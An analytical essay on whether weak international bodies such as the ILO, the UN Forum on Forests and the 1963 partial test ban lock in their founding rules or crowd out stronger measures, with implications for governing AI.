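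Hansenne's successor, Juan Somavia, wanted closer links with campaign groups and with workers in the informal economy, whom neither unions nor employers represented well. Unions and employers, who agreed on little else by then, responded in 2002 with a resolution reaffirming that the ILO had three parties. It also required staff to consult them about which outside groups to work with. Only France recorded a concern about the vulnerable people this left out.

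The ILO's attempts to measure countries' performance were little more successful. Its staff prepared an index to compare countries on "decent work", but in 2003 a conference of labour statisticians overwhelmingly opposed using such an index to rank them. The ILO later closed the department responsible for the index. In 2008 the governing body approved indicators, but only for comparing each country with its own past performance.

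One reform succeeded in 1998, when the conference adopted a declaration of fundamental principles. It bound members in general terms to respect freedom of association and to oppose forced labour, child labour and discrimination. Employers supported it because it added no new obligations. Two more declarations followed by 2009. The founding structure allowed general statements but blocked inspection and comparison, the powers a weak body would need to become stronger.

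Baccaro and Mele conclude that an institution's structure locks in the interests and balance of power present at its founding. This may overstate the role of structure. They note that an earlier director-general shifted the ILO towards technical assistance in the 1950s and 1960s under the same allocation of seats, and that other scholars blame the ILO's problems on poor management or think it renewed itself quite well. One of the two worked at the ILO for years, which gave them inside knowledge and perhaps a bias. Developing countries opposed the social label for trade reasons and would presumably have opposed it in a new body too.

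The ILO's history also bears on whether an existing body can keep states from creating stronger rules elsewhere. In the mid-1990s the United States and France wanted the World Trade Organization (WTO), which can authorise trade penalties, to deal with labour standards. WTO ministers meeting in Singapore in 1996 declared that the subject belonged to the ILO. Baccaro and Mele report that many of the developing countries involved aimed to keep labour standards out of trade rules rather than to strengthen the ILO. The episode comes close to supporting the entrenchment claim, because the ILO gave these countries a respectable place to send the issue, but they would have fought the proposal even if the ILO had not existed.

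### From sulphur to carbon

A fixed rule can spread beyond the body that first adopted it when other agreements copy its design. Diplomats call promises to cut a pollutant by a percentage, from a base year, by a deadline "targets and timetables". In 1985 members of the convention on long-range air pollution in Europe and North America agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. The Montreal Protocol used the same form for ozone-depleting chemicals two years later. Kyoto then gave industrialised countries targets that averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. Many pledges under the Paris Agreement still take this form, including the European Union's pledge to cut emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030.

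The format suited the earlier problems better. Much of the sulphur came from power stations that could fit filters or burn cleaner coal, and a small number of companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly every part of an economy, so growth, fuel prices and the weather also affect whether a government meets its target for a given year. Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner argued in 2007 that Kyoto's designers had borrowed too quickly from treaties on ozone, acid rain and nuclear weapons. The designers also borrowed selectively, since Kyoto has nothing like Montreal's restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty.

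A shared format is only weak evidence of copying, though, because a percentage and a date are an obvious way to promise a cut in anything. The template also didn't bind everyone who used it. In 1994, the air pollution convention's members moved to different sulphur limits for different countries, based partly on how much acid local soils and lakes could absorb. The clearest copying in the climate case is in the draft rules of procedure, where the template was the stronger option, because the oil exporters got their veto by preventing members from adopting the usual voting rule.

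AI rules may already have a template of this kind. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in its law on frontier models later that year. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, legislators elsewhere could copy a threshold that no longer distinguishes dangerous models from others.

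### Starting small and deep

If founding rules tend to stay, it matters a great deal which states write them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, used this to explain why many organisations start with few members and expand. In their model, a small group that begins with demanding rules and gradually admits others ends up with deeper cooperation (rules that require more of members) than a body that includes everyone from the start.

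A simplified version has five states, each with a preferred depth of cooperation. On a scale where 0 means no cooperation, A prefers 10, B 9, C 7, D 5 and E 2. Each state wants the body's actual depth to be as close as possible to its preference, and joins or stays if it likes that depth at least as much as no cooperation. E therefore accepts any depth up to 4, and D any depth up to 10.

Suppose all five start a body together and decide by consensus. They can agree to move from 0 to 2, but E blocks any further step, so the depth stays at 2. If A and B instead start the body alone, they agree on 9. C joins because 9 is closer to its preferred 7 than 0 is, and D joins for a similar reason, while E stays out. C and D would both like to lower the depth, but A and B can now use the consensus rule to block the change.

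| Founders | Decision rule | Final depth | Final members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Consensus | 2 | A, B, C, D, E |
| A and B, then others | Consensus | 9 | A, B, C, D |
| All five | Majority | 7 | A, B, C, D |
| A and B, then others | Majority | 9 | A, B, C, D |

With majority voting, all five would settle on 7, the middle preference, and E would leave. Starting small still does better, but by 2 points, compared with 7 with a veto, so most of the advantage comes from the veto. A rule that keeps an inclusive body at a low level also protects a demanding one from dilution, so lock-in can preserve strong rules as well as prevent them.

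The result requires that A and B can gain from cooperating on their own, that latecomers have to accept the existing rules, and that outsiders miss out on the benefits. The last condition often holds in trade, where members can limit their lower tariffs to each other. It is much less true of clean air or a stable climate, which C and D could enjoy without joining.

The result also depends on how much of the activity E accounts for. A rough measure of what a body achieves is its depth multiplied by the share of the activity it covers. By that measure, an inclusive body with a depth of 2 scores 2. The four-member body scores 9 times the share outside E, so it does better unless E accounts for more than about 78 per cent of the activity. In most fields no single state comes close to that share, but E could well exceed it if it stands for the one or two countries where companies train the most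 capable AI models.

Another assumption is that all members follow the same rule. Gilligan (2004) argued that the trade-off between wide membership and deep cooperation does not arise when members can take on different levels of commitment. If E could promise 2 while A promised 10, including E would not require the others to promise less. The climate convention used lists of countries to set different commitments, and its experience suggests that such commitments can also become hard to change.

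World trade offers some support for the concern about large memberships that follows from the model. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a working paper on the WTO and its predecessor, the GATT, finds that both raised trade most when they had the fewest members, and that the effect faded as more countries joined, until it was no longer statistically significant. Negotiations also slowed. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent in 1947, while a later round among 125 parties took 91 months to reach 38 per cent. But the first members may have been the countries with most to gain, and countries probably cut the easiest tariffs first.

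The model is a reason not to start AI governance with a weak institution that includes everyone and works by consensus. It applies less to a small club that starts with shallow rules, because the founders' veto would have no demanding rules to protect.

### Change without amendment

Institutions can also change a good deal while their founding texts stay the same. In 2010, James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen described four ways this happens gradually. In *layering*, people add new rules alongside old ones, and in *displacement*, new rules replace the old ones. In *conversion*, people put an existing rule to a new use or give it a new meaning. In *drift*, the rule stays the same, but its effect changes because circumstances do.

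The climate talks have examples of nearly all these kinds of change. The country lists drifted as countries outside them grew richer, and the Paris Agreement then displaced them as the basis for emissions pledges. An example of layering came at COP31, where, Carbon Brief reports, around 80 countries signed up to a target for electricity's share of energy use without waiting for the formal negotiations to endorse it.

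Even the consensus rule has been reinterpreted. In Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final agreements, but Mexico's Patricia Espinosa, who was presiding, adopted them anyway, declaring that "consensus does not mean unanimity". *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) argues that presiding officers can interpret consensus this way whenever they choose, because nobody has formally defined it and no rule would have to change.

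However, the method is unreliable. When the chair of the 2012 talks in Doha ignored a Russian request to speak, Russia demanded a full review of decision-making, and the dispute paralysed one of the convention's subsidiary bodies for an entire session in 2013. In 2018, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States blocked a text that would have welcomed a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. Whether an objection blocks a decision seems to depend on who objects and who is chairing.

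Mahoney and Thelen's theory also gives only limited reason to expect weak bodies to reform their rules. They expect displacement and conversion mainly where defenders of the old rules have weak vetoes. Where vetoes are strong, they expect layering if the rule leaves little room for interpretation and drift if it leaves a lot. An AI forum with a vague mandate and a habit of consensus fits the conditions for drift, in which the rules stay the same while the technology changes.

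Arrangements added on top of the founding rules can be strong if someone outside the body applies pressure. After the ILO dropped the social label, the US government asked it to inspect clothing factories in Cambodia and paid for the work. Access to the American market depended on the results. This gave the ILO something like the inspection role its members had refused, though only for one industry in one country. The voluntary electricity target has no such outside pressure behind it and covers only the countries that wanted it.

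### Long freezes and short thaws

Formal reform does happen, but in bursts. Manulak (2022), in *Change in Global Environmental Politics*, found that states concluded more than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties within two two-year periods. The first was around the UN's 1972 environment conference in Stockholm, and the second was around the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which governments timed to mark Stockholm's twentieth anniversary. Most of the problems on the Rio agenda had been building for at least a decade, and the institutional reforms had been discussed for at least five years.

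Manulak's explanation is that reform takes a great deal of work and is worthwhile only if many governments attempt it together. Before negotiating, each government has to study the options, settle disputes between ministries and get a mandate from its cabinet, whose time is among a government's scarcest resources. No government wants to do this work while the others are busy elsewhere. With an anniversary, every government knows when the others will be ready. A visible crisis can have the same effect, as the discovery of the ozone hole did in 1985.

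If this is right, a mandate can stay unchanged for years even when most members want to change it and nobody is using a veto. It can also then change without a war or a shift in the balance of power. Manulak says no outside shock persuasively explains why Rio happened when it did, but the Cold War had just ended and public concern about the environment was high, so the anniversary may explain only part of the timing. His count also covers new treaties, not amendments to old ones. It shows that states add agreements in bursts, which is not quite the same as changing the bodies they already have.

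An anniversary does not guarantee reform either. Jakovleski (2019) notes that the ILO's Centenary Declaration, issued in 2019, proposed no new form of representation for informal workers, the group Somavia had tried to reach twenty years earlier. Governments, unions and employers had all prepared for the centenary, but those who held seats still had no reason to give any up.

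## Whether a weak body uses up the political attention a stronger one needs

Manulak argues that reform has to wait until many governments have attention to spare for it. If so, a weak institution could prolong the wait in two ways, which people often confuse.

A weak body could draw political attention away from a stronger one in two ways. First, diplomats who spend a week preparing for a forum that can only hold discussions have one less week to draft a treaty. Second, voters and campaigners see that governments have done something about the problem, feel less worried, and stop pressing for more.

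The two mechanisms should produce different evidence. If lost time causes the harm, the harm should grow with the number of meetings, be greatest for small delegations, and occur even when no voter has heard of the body. If relief causes it, even a body that takes up no time could do harm, as long as people know about it and believe it works. Telling them how little it does should then undo the harm.

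Researchers do not seem to have measured the effect of lost time on international negotiations, but a rough calculation suggests its size. A small foreign ministry might have one official for AI, who works 220 days a year. A two-day annual dialogue with three working weeks of preparation takes 17 of those days, or about 8 per cent. Five such bodies take 85 days, or 39 per cent. Weak bodies therefore take up much of the official's time only when there are several of them. Even then, they would hardly affect a ministry with twenty people working on AI, and the countries whose consent an AI inspectorate would need most, the United States and China, can send large delegations. Some meetings may even lead to more staff, since a minister who has to give a summit speech may hire the ministry's first AI specialist to write it.

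Nearly all the experimental evidence is about relief.

### A nudge and a carbon tax

The most direct tests are six experiments that three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published in 2019. The researchers asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax and a "nudge", here a rule that puts households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opt out. The nudge costs people almost nothing and cuts emissions much less than the tax would.

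In the basic design, half the participants chose between the tax and doing nothing. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. They could still choose the tax if they wanted it, so adding the nudge did not force support for the tax to fall. In the later experiments, some participants decided whether to support the tax before they heard of the nudge, and others decided about the nudge first.

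| Participants compared | Support for tax, no nudge yet (%) | Support for tax, nudge on offer or decided first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 201 members of the public | 70 | 55 |
| 401, tax described neutrally | 72 | 63 |
| 399, cost of the tax stressed | 46 | 38 |
| About 400, cost stressed | 45 | 26 |
| About 400, cost stressed, nudge about pensions | 44 | 44 |
| 409, order of decisions varied | 61 | 43 |
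| 321 graduates of a public policy school, order varied | 76 | 59 |
| 379, order varied | 70 | 60 |

Support for the tax fell by 8 to 19 points in every comparison except the one with the pension nudge. That exception rules out a general reluctance to adopt two policies at once. Three of the seven falls could individually be due to chance, but the average effect across all seven, 0.3 standard deviations, is modest and fairly secure. People who decided on the tax first were just as willing to adopt the nudge afterwards.

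The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Participants in the first experiment rated it about as effective as the tax. In the last experiment, some participants learned how little the nudge would do before they decided on the tax. Of these, 72 per cent supported the tax, compared with 60 per cent of those who considered the nudge without that information. The information hardly changed support for the nudge.

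False hope may be only part of the explanation. Some people who chose the tax over doing nothing probably never liked it much and just wanted somebody to act. They preferred the nudge, and nobody had misled them. Either way, a weak start could draw support away from a stronger measure, which may depend on the votes of people who would settle for less.

How much the fall matters also depends on how much support a measure needs. If it needs a majority, the nudge changed the result in only one of the seven comparisons, where support fell from 61 to 43 per cent. In the other six, the tax either kept its majority or had none to begin with.

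### Companies, households and estuaries

An AI summit is more like a company's promise to behave better than a default electricity plan. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how such promises affect three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

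If that last result carries over to AI, the universal membership that gives a UN body its legitimacy may also make a weak arrangement look sufficient. If only a few willing states formed a club, the remaining gap in governance would be obvious.

A preempted rule may still be adopted later. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds, using a formal model of firms, activists and regulators, that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Because AI changes so fast, a delay of a few years could matter nearly as much as never adopting the rule.

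Seth Werfel's *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) used surveys in Japan, where the government had asked people to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. According to Stanford University's *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (2017), about 12,000 people answered a question on raising a carbon tax, and half of them also got a checklist for marking the energy-saving things they already did. The checklist group was about 13 per cent less likely to support the tax.

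Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against the tax the most, which fits his view that people feel they have done enough. A checklist with a single very easy action made no difference, which suggests that a two-day annual dialogue might be too slight to reassure anyone. But ticking a box to say that recycling was important made people 15 per cent less likely to support the tax, so very little can be enough to reassure people.

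These studies all concern opinions about a policy. In 2004, the political scientist Mark Lubell studied institutions, comparing American estuaries that had a federally sponsored partnership of local interests with estuaries that had none. People in the partnerships agreed with one another more, but Lubell found no matching rise in cooperation. Critics expect something similar from weak AI bodies, where delegates come away with a sense of progress and go on behaving as before. The relief mechanism also requires evidence that this sense of progress makes people drop a demand for binding rules, which Lubell's finding does not provide.

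### Studies that found no effect, or the opposite one

Werfel's result has not held up in every study. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, repeated his checklist with 3,182 adults in the American states that share one large electricity grid. One group ticked off their sustainable habits, a second also wrote a sentence or two on how those habits related to their values, and a third did neither. Everyone then rated a state carbon tax of $50 a ton. Half read that it would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, and half that industries would have to pay.

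Support for the tax fell only when people ticked the list of habits without thinking about their values and then read that they would have to pay the tax themselves. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that such people feel a tax punishes them for what they already do. Support rose when people connected the habits to their values.

Three further American surveys, conducted in 2021 and 2022 with nearly 6,000 participants in total, are even harder to reconcile with the relief mechanism. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* reports that people reminded of their past actions felt more strongly that they had done enough, but were no less willing to act collectively. Their support for a carbon tax on companies rose, and their support for one on individuals did not change. So a person can feel that enough has been done in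 one area and still want more done in another.

In *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, Lacasse (2017) asked people to change their behaviour, whereas most studies of this kind only ask them to recall it. Some of the 125 participants, who were recruited through community organisations, adopted a new green habit for three weeks. They became more likely to contact their senator about climate change, although their views on policy hardly changed. The sample is small, but contacting a senator is closer to political pressure than answering a survey question. In another American experiment, published in 2021, conservatives and moderates became more supportive of climate action after reading about what companies were already doing, so modest action can evidently win over people who had opposed any action.

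Other studies have continued to find crowding out. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, in which a message about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy in farming.

Most of these findings would fit together if people stop supporting a strong measure when they would have to pay for it themselves. New Zealand's smallholders might well expect to bear the cost of farm policy, and Japanese households would have paid the carbon tax. If that is right, support for an AI inspectorate should be fairly safe, because most voters would expect the cost to fall on a few large companies. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues count against this explanation, because voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulations even though those regulations applied to firms.

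How a small action is presented also seems to affect whether it crowds out support for larger ones. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews this literature and recommends describing small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Founders of weak AI governance bodies usually describe them this way already.

### What is known about AI

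Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether voluntary AI commitments lower support for binding AI rules. Researchers could easily run one by telling a random half of their respondents about an existing summit or company pledge, then asking all of them whether they support an inspectorate. The existing evidence is a set of polls and one or two hints.

Polls still show plenty of public demand for AI regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), nearly three years after the first AI summit and the first set of company pledges to the White House, American voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its wording may be slanted, but *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found similar preferences when it asked people in seven countries to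 compare regulatory packages. On average, they favoured government authority over private authority and international rules over national ones, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms. Neither result shows what demand would have been without the summits and pledges.

One figure in the AI Policy Institute's poll does look like crowding out. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the pollsters offered safety standards as an alternative. But an alternative draws support away from a ban by design, whereas people could support both the nudge and the tax. The standards were also rules, so the result is a poor guide to what a purely voluntary scheme would do.

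Voluntary pledges could lower public demand for rules by raising trust in companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found, in most of its statistical models, that people who trusted the AI industry gave less support to regulation of any strictness. This is a correlation, and people who dislike regulation may be readier to trust companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored sixteen signatories on their public record, warns that a pledge can give the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. That worry is reasonable, but its scores do not measure what the public believed about the companies.

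### From survey answers to governments

One reason to expect a smaller effect in real negotiations than in these experiments is that experimenters tell every participant about the weak measure, whereas most voters will never hear of a UN panel. If learning about a weak body lowers a person's support for a treaty by 15 points, and one voter in five learns about it, total support falls by only 3 points.

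Public opinion also has to influence the negotiations. A government's position on an AI treaty depends on its security ministries, its companies and what its rivals do. One powerful state can make a treaty fail, and its leaders may pay little attention to foreign or even domestic polls.

Officials can show this effect too. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, they reacted much as voters did. So did the policy school graduates in the carbon tax experiments, more than half of whom had held a post in which they influenced policy. These respondents were answering hypothetical questions on their own, without instructions from a minister, but their answers at least show that expertise does not remove the effect.

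Activists may be the group to worry about most. Few voters would campaign for an AI inspectorate, so the pressure for one would come from a small number of organisations with small budgets. If a summit persuades even some of them to move on to another cause, or to spend the year commenting on its declaration, that pressure could fall sharply without any change in the polls. For these organisations, the time and relief mechanisms operate together.

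The experiments also last minutes, whereas a weak body meets for years. Its reports may keep reassuring people or keep alarming them, and a single survey can't show which. Finding out requires looking at a case in which governments took a partial measure and the public had decades to respond.

### The partial test ban of 1963

The usual example is the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. The treaty bound its parties, so it was not a weak institution in the full sense, but it was a limited measure that many of its supporters wanted as a step to a complete ban. A treaty banning all tests was not adopted for another 33 years.

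Fear of fallout drove the politics of nuclear testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, with radioactive debris, and one of the crew died. Protests against testing grew in many countries. In 1958 the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing, and the United States and Britain agreed to do the same while the three countries negotiated a comprehensive ban. The moratorium held for nearly three years.

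The test ban talks stalled over inspections. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that a conference of experts had concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The rest were hard to tell from earthquakes. American officials wanted to visit suspicious sites, at first about 20 times a year, but the Soviet government thought the inspectors would be spies.

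The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. That August, American and British negotiators offered the Soviet Union a choice of two draft treaties, one comprehensive and one limited, and it rejected both. In July 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would accept a limited ban, which needed no inspections, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days.

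Kimball and Boese write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that the treaty removed the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, which "unexpectedly tempered public pressure" for a comprehensive ban and other arms control. The later record is consistent with crowding out. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), nobody made a serious attempt to revive the comprehensive ban until Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. Governments did not conclude one until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

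Testing became more frequent after the treaty. The Archive counts 331 American and 221 Soviet tests before the treaty. It describes all of them as atmospheric, but the American figure appears to include underground tests. Official lists give totals of 1,054 American and 715 Soviet tests by the time the two countries stopped in the early 1990s. That leaves roughly 720 American and 490 Soviet tests after the treaty, all underground. The American average rose from about 18 tests a year to about 25.

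The comprehensive ban, however, had already failed when the partial one succeeded. By 1963 President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections a year, and Khrushchev, who had offered two or three, withdrew that offer before the talks in Moscow began. James Goodby, who drafted much of the partial treaty, recalled in interviews collected by ADST, an oral history project on American diplomacy, that the Senate was unlikely to ratify a comprehensive ban with only three inspections a year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing in every environment, and their opposition in Senate hearings would have defeated a comprehensive ban. In the short run, then, a comprehensive ban had almost no chance even without the partial one.

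The partial treaty also achieved its main purpose. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign, but they stopped testing above ground after 1974 and 1980 respectively. An American government study later tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths. Holding out for a full ban in 1963 would have meant more such fallout in the meantime.

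Crowding out is more plausible for the years after 1963. Public pressure had helped produce the 1958 moratorium, but it lost its main cause once the fallout was mostly gone. Officials seem to have thought the pressure could return. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, and a State Department document that the Archive published describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" between the superpowers not to publicise the leaks, partly to avoid criticism of testing in general. Even so, when Carter wanted a full ban, Pentagon doubts and Cold War tensions stalled the talks. More public pressure might have overcome that resistance, but there is no way to tell.

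Lost time explains almost none of this. Goodby remembered that hardly anyone in the State Department was interested in the test ban, so he and one colleague, Thomas Pickering, did most of the drafting of the partial treaty over a single summer, while also working on a comprehensive one. Political support in Washington was scarcer. To win over the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. These institutions had the most to lose from a comprehensive ban, so the concessions strengthened the opponents of the next treaty. This danger is separate from lost time or relief, and it grows with how much a first measure restricts. A panel that only writes reports would not need to win anyone over with such concessions.

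Kennedy presented the treaty to Americans as "an important first step", much as Raimi later recommended, and pressure still fell. But people had good reason to relax in 1963, because the danger that frightened them had mostly ended. An AI panel or summit removes no danger by itself, so it could reassure the public only by appearing to do more than it does. The carbon tax experiments suggest that this kind of reassurance weakens once people learn how little a measure achieves.

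## How states use a weak body to refuse a stronger one

The claim is that some governments that do not want a full measure support a weaker one so they can refuse the full one with fewer consequences. Kennedy, by contrast, wanted a full test ban and accepted a partial one because he could not get it. Most of the evidence for the claim comes from Radoslav Dimitrov, who has attended UN environmental negotiations since 1999 and joined the European Union's delegation to the climate talks in 2009.

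### Empty bodies and decoys

In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics*, Dimitrov (2019) uses "empty" to describe an institution's mandate, so anyone can check the label by reading the founding text. "Decoy" describes how governments use the institution, so checking it requires evidence of that use. The claim that governments founded the institution as a decoy also requires evidence of what they intended.

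An institution can be empty without being a decoy, and vice versa. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, has no power to make policy, so it is empty on a literal reading. But it is not a decoy, because its founders wanted an assessment of the science and got one. The International Labour Organization can adopt binding conventions, so it is not empty. But trade ministers used it as a decoy if they referred labour standards to it in 1996 only to keep those standards out of trade rules.

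A body that performs badly, like Gray's zombies, also differs from an empty one. Better staff might help it carry out its mandate, but they would make little difference to an empty body, because its mandate requires so little.

Dimitrov took part in 21 rounds of negotiations over ten years and interviewed 44 diplomats and policymakers from 24 countries, as well as other officials and observers. A participant can find out why delegates fought over a word, which official records rarely explain, but readers have to trust one observer's account of private meetings. Dimitrov also chose cases that had turned out empty, so the study can show how governments empty an institution, but not how often weak bodies serve as decoys.

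In *Hostage to Norms*, Dimitrov (2005) attributes governments' choice to create hollow bodies, rather than let failed talks lapse, to a norm of environmental multilateralism, the expectation that governments deal with environmental problems together. The norm makes it embarrassing to walk away even from talks that are making no progress, so governments create a hollow body and all join it. This supports the refusal claim's second premise, that governments have something to lose by refusing openly. It also allows a more innocent explanation of hollow bodies, since governments might create one to save face without planning to block anything later.

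### How the UN Forum on Forests came about

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, industrialised countries wanted a treaty on forests. Many developing countries, with Malaysia prominent among them, refused, and governments settled for non-binding Forest Principles. In 1995 the UN set up a temporary panel to continue the discussion. The panel produced about 140 proposals for action, but its members could not agree whether to start negotiating a treaty. In 1997 the General Assembly replaced it with a second temporary body, the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests, to work towards consensus on international arrangements, possibly including a binding one.

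In an interview for The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), Dimitrov says that Canada and the European Union wanted a binding treaty, while the United States and Brazil led the opposition, which included most developing countries.

The temporary forum held its last session in New York in early 2000. Dimitrov, Fry and colleagues (2000) recorded the opening positions for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN environmental talks. Canada wanted a committee to negotiate a convention. The EU had supported a binding agreement but was open to other proposals. Brazil described the Forest Principles as the most comprehensive instrument on forests and stressed the lack of consensus on a binding one. African environment ministers would not support a treaty unless it had a workable way to pay for it. They preferred better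 coordination of what already existed and a new permanent forum.

Dimitrov recalls that, with time running out, the United States proposed a permanent organisation for non-binding discussions. Opponents of a treaty rejected any text containing the words "negotiations", "legally binding" or "treaty". Delegates reached a deal on 12 February. That October, the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) adopted without a vote a resolution creating the UN Forum on Forests.

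Reports from the session suggest that the United States was not alone in wanting a new forest body, although Dimitrov says in the interview that everybody else was against the American idea at first. On the first day, the African ministers asked for a permanent forum, and the EU noted broad support for making the forest dialogue permanent. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 February 2000* (2000), the session's co-chairs, from Iran and Finland, then presented their own draft, which would have set up a UN Forest Council. The United States may still have done the most to decide what the new body could not do.

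The two sides left their disagreement about a treaty unresolved and agreed on a clause that postponed the question. Within five years, the forum would consider recommending "the parameters of a mandate for developing a legal framework" (United Nations 2001). A treaty would therefore require several more decisions. The forum had to consider the question and agree on a recommendation, which could cover only the limits of a mandate. The General Assembly would then have to grant the mandate, and negotiators would have to write the framework, which need not be a treaty. Supporters could read the clause as a promise to open treaty talks by 2005, while opponents could read it as a promise only to consider the question.

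*United Nations* (2000), an article in the magazine Down To Earth, took the hopeful view. It reported that governments had agreed on a permanent body to protect forests and were "moving closer to talks" on a treaty, though not as close as Canada wanted. A decoy depends on this kind of coverage, but the article's reading was reasonable in March 2000, when nobody knew what the forum would do with the clause.

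### Who emptied it

Dimitrov told The Ecopolitics Podcast that governments went through the mandate word by word to make sure the forum could not make forest policy, carry it out or fund anyone else's. Dimitrov also found that supporters of a treaty helped, hoping that a powerless forum would fail and that its failure would show a treaty was necessary.

This makes a weak mandate harder to interpret, because the final text does not show which restrictions came from opponents of a treaty and which from its supporters. Counting on the forum to prove a point by failing was also a poor gamble, because the restrictions had removed most of the tasks at which people could see it fail.

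Calling the forum "empty" is a slight overstatement. ECOSOC's *Report on the 4th session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000) lists among the forum's functions providing a place to develop policy, raising money, and monitoring and assessing progress. The forum could therefore discuss policy and publish awkward facts about governments' progress, but it could not oblige them to do anything. That makes it an ordinary weak institution, much like the AI bodies.

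### What became of the five-year clause

ECOSOC (2003) gave a group of experts five days in September 2004 to consider the clause, and the forum discussed it the following May. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026), members agreed in principle at the 2005 session to negotiate, at some future date, the terms of reference for a voluntary code or international understanding. In 2007 the forum adopted an instrument that was explicitly not legally binding. Members renamed it the UN Forest Instrument in 2015 and extended the whole arrangement to 2030.

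Dimitrov reports that opponents also used the forum's mandate against proposals made inside it. When a delegate suggested a policy measure, opponents could have it ruled out of order because the forum had no authority to adopt policy. This is an easy way to refuse, since the objector doesn't have to argue against the measure or admit to disliking it.

The forum still meets. About 400 people attended its May 2026 session, where its secretariat reported that the world's forest area had shrunk by 40 million hectares in ten years. Voluntary contributions to its trust fund had fallen by 53 per cent in 2025, and the secretariat had received only 48 of the voluntary reports that members are supposed to submit.

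Governments have, however, done much of their later work on tropical forests outside the forum, under the climate convention. Brazil, which had helped lead the opposition to a forest treaty, used its presidency of the 2025 climate conference to promote a roadmap for ending deforestation and a fund that pays countries to keep tropical forests standing. In a 2026 resolution, the forum encouraged its members to contribute to both. The forum evidently did not prevent other work on forests, although none of that work has produced a forest treaty.

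Dimitrov's second UN example is the Commission on Sustainable Development, which governments created after the Rio summit to follow up on the summit's decisions. The two temporary forest bodies reported to it. The commission could review progress and make recommendations but could not bind anybody, and in 2013 governments replaced it with a forum that cannot bind anybody either. That fits the worry that one weak body may follow another. It is weaker evidence that states use such bodies to refuse stronger ones, because sustainable development covers nearly everything and there was no particular treaty for the commission to block.

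### Copenhagen

The Copenhagen Accord is harder to classify. In December 2009, 119 heads of state and government attended a climate conference in Copenhagen that the public expected to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Dimitrov says governments had agreed beforehand not to conclude anything binding. On the last evening, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main points of a short text. It endorsed the goal of keeping warming below 2°C, invited countries to list their own emissions pledges, and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. Earlier drafts had included a deadline for a binding treaty, but the final text did not. The full conference only "took note" of the accord because Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few others objected.

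Dimitrov considers the Accord empty because it obliged nobody to do anything, while its grand name let governments claim they had agreed on something. A delegate at the talks argued that failing openly would be better because it would keep up the pressure for a treaty. Dimitrov thinks the delegate was right, and that the talks continued because the conference rejected the Accord. If the conference had adopted it, governments could have presented it as the new climate agreement and stopped negotiating.

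There is a good case for the opposite reading, that the Accord was an early version of what followed. A year later in Cancún, the conference formally adopted the Accord's temperature and finance goals and brought the national pledges into the UN process, including those from the United States and China, neither of which had a binding target under Kyoto. The Paris Agreement of 2015 then used the same basic method, in which each government writes its own pledge.

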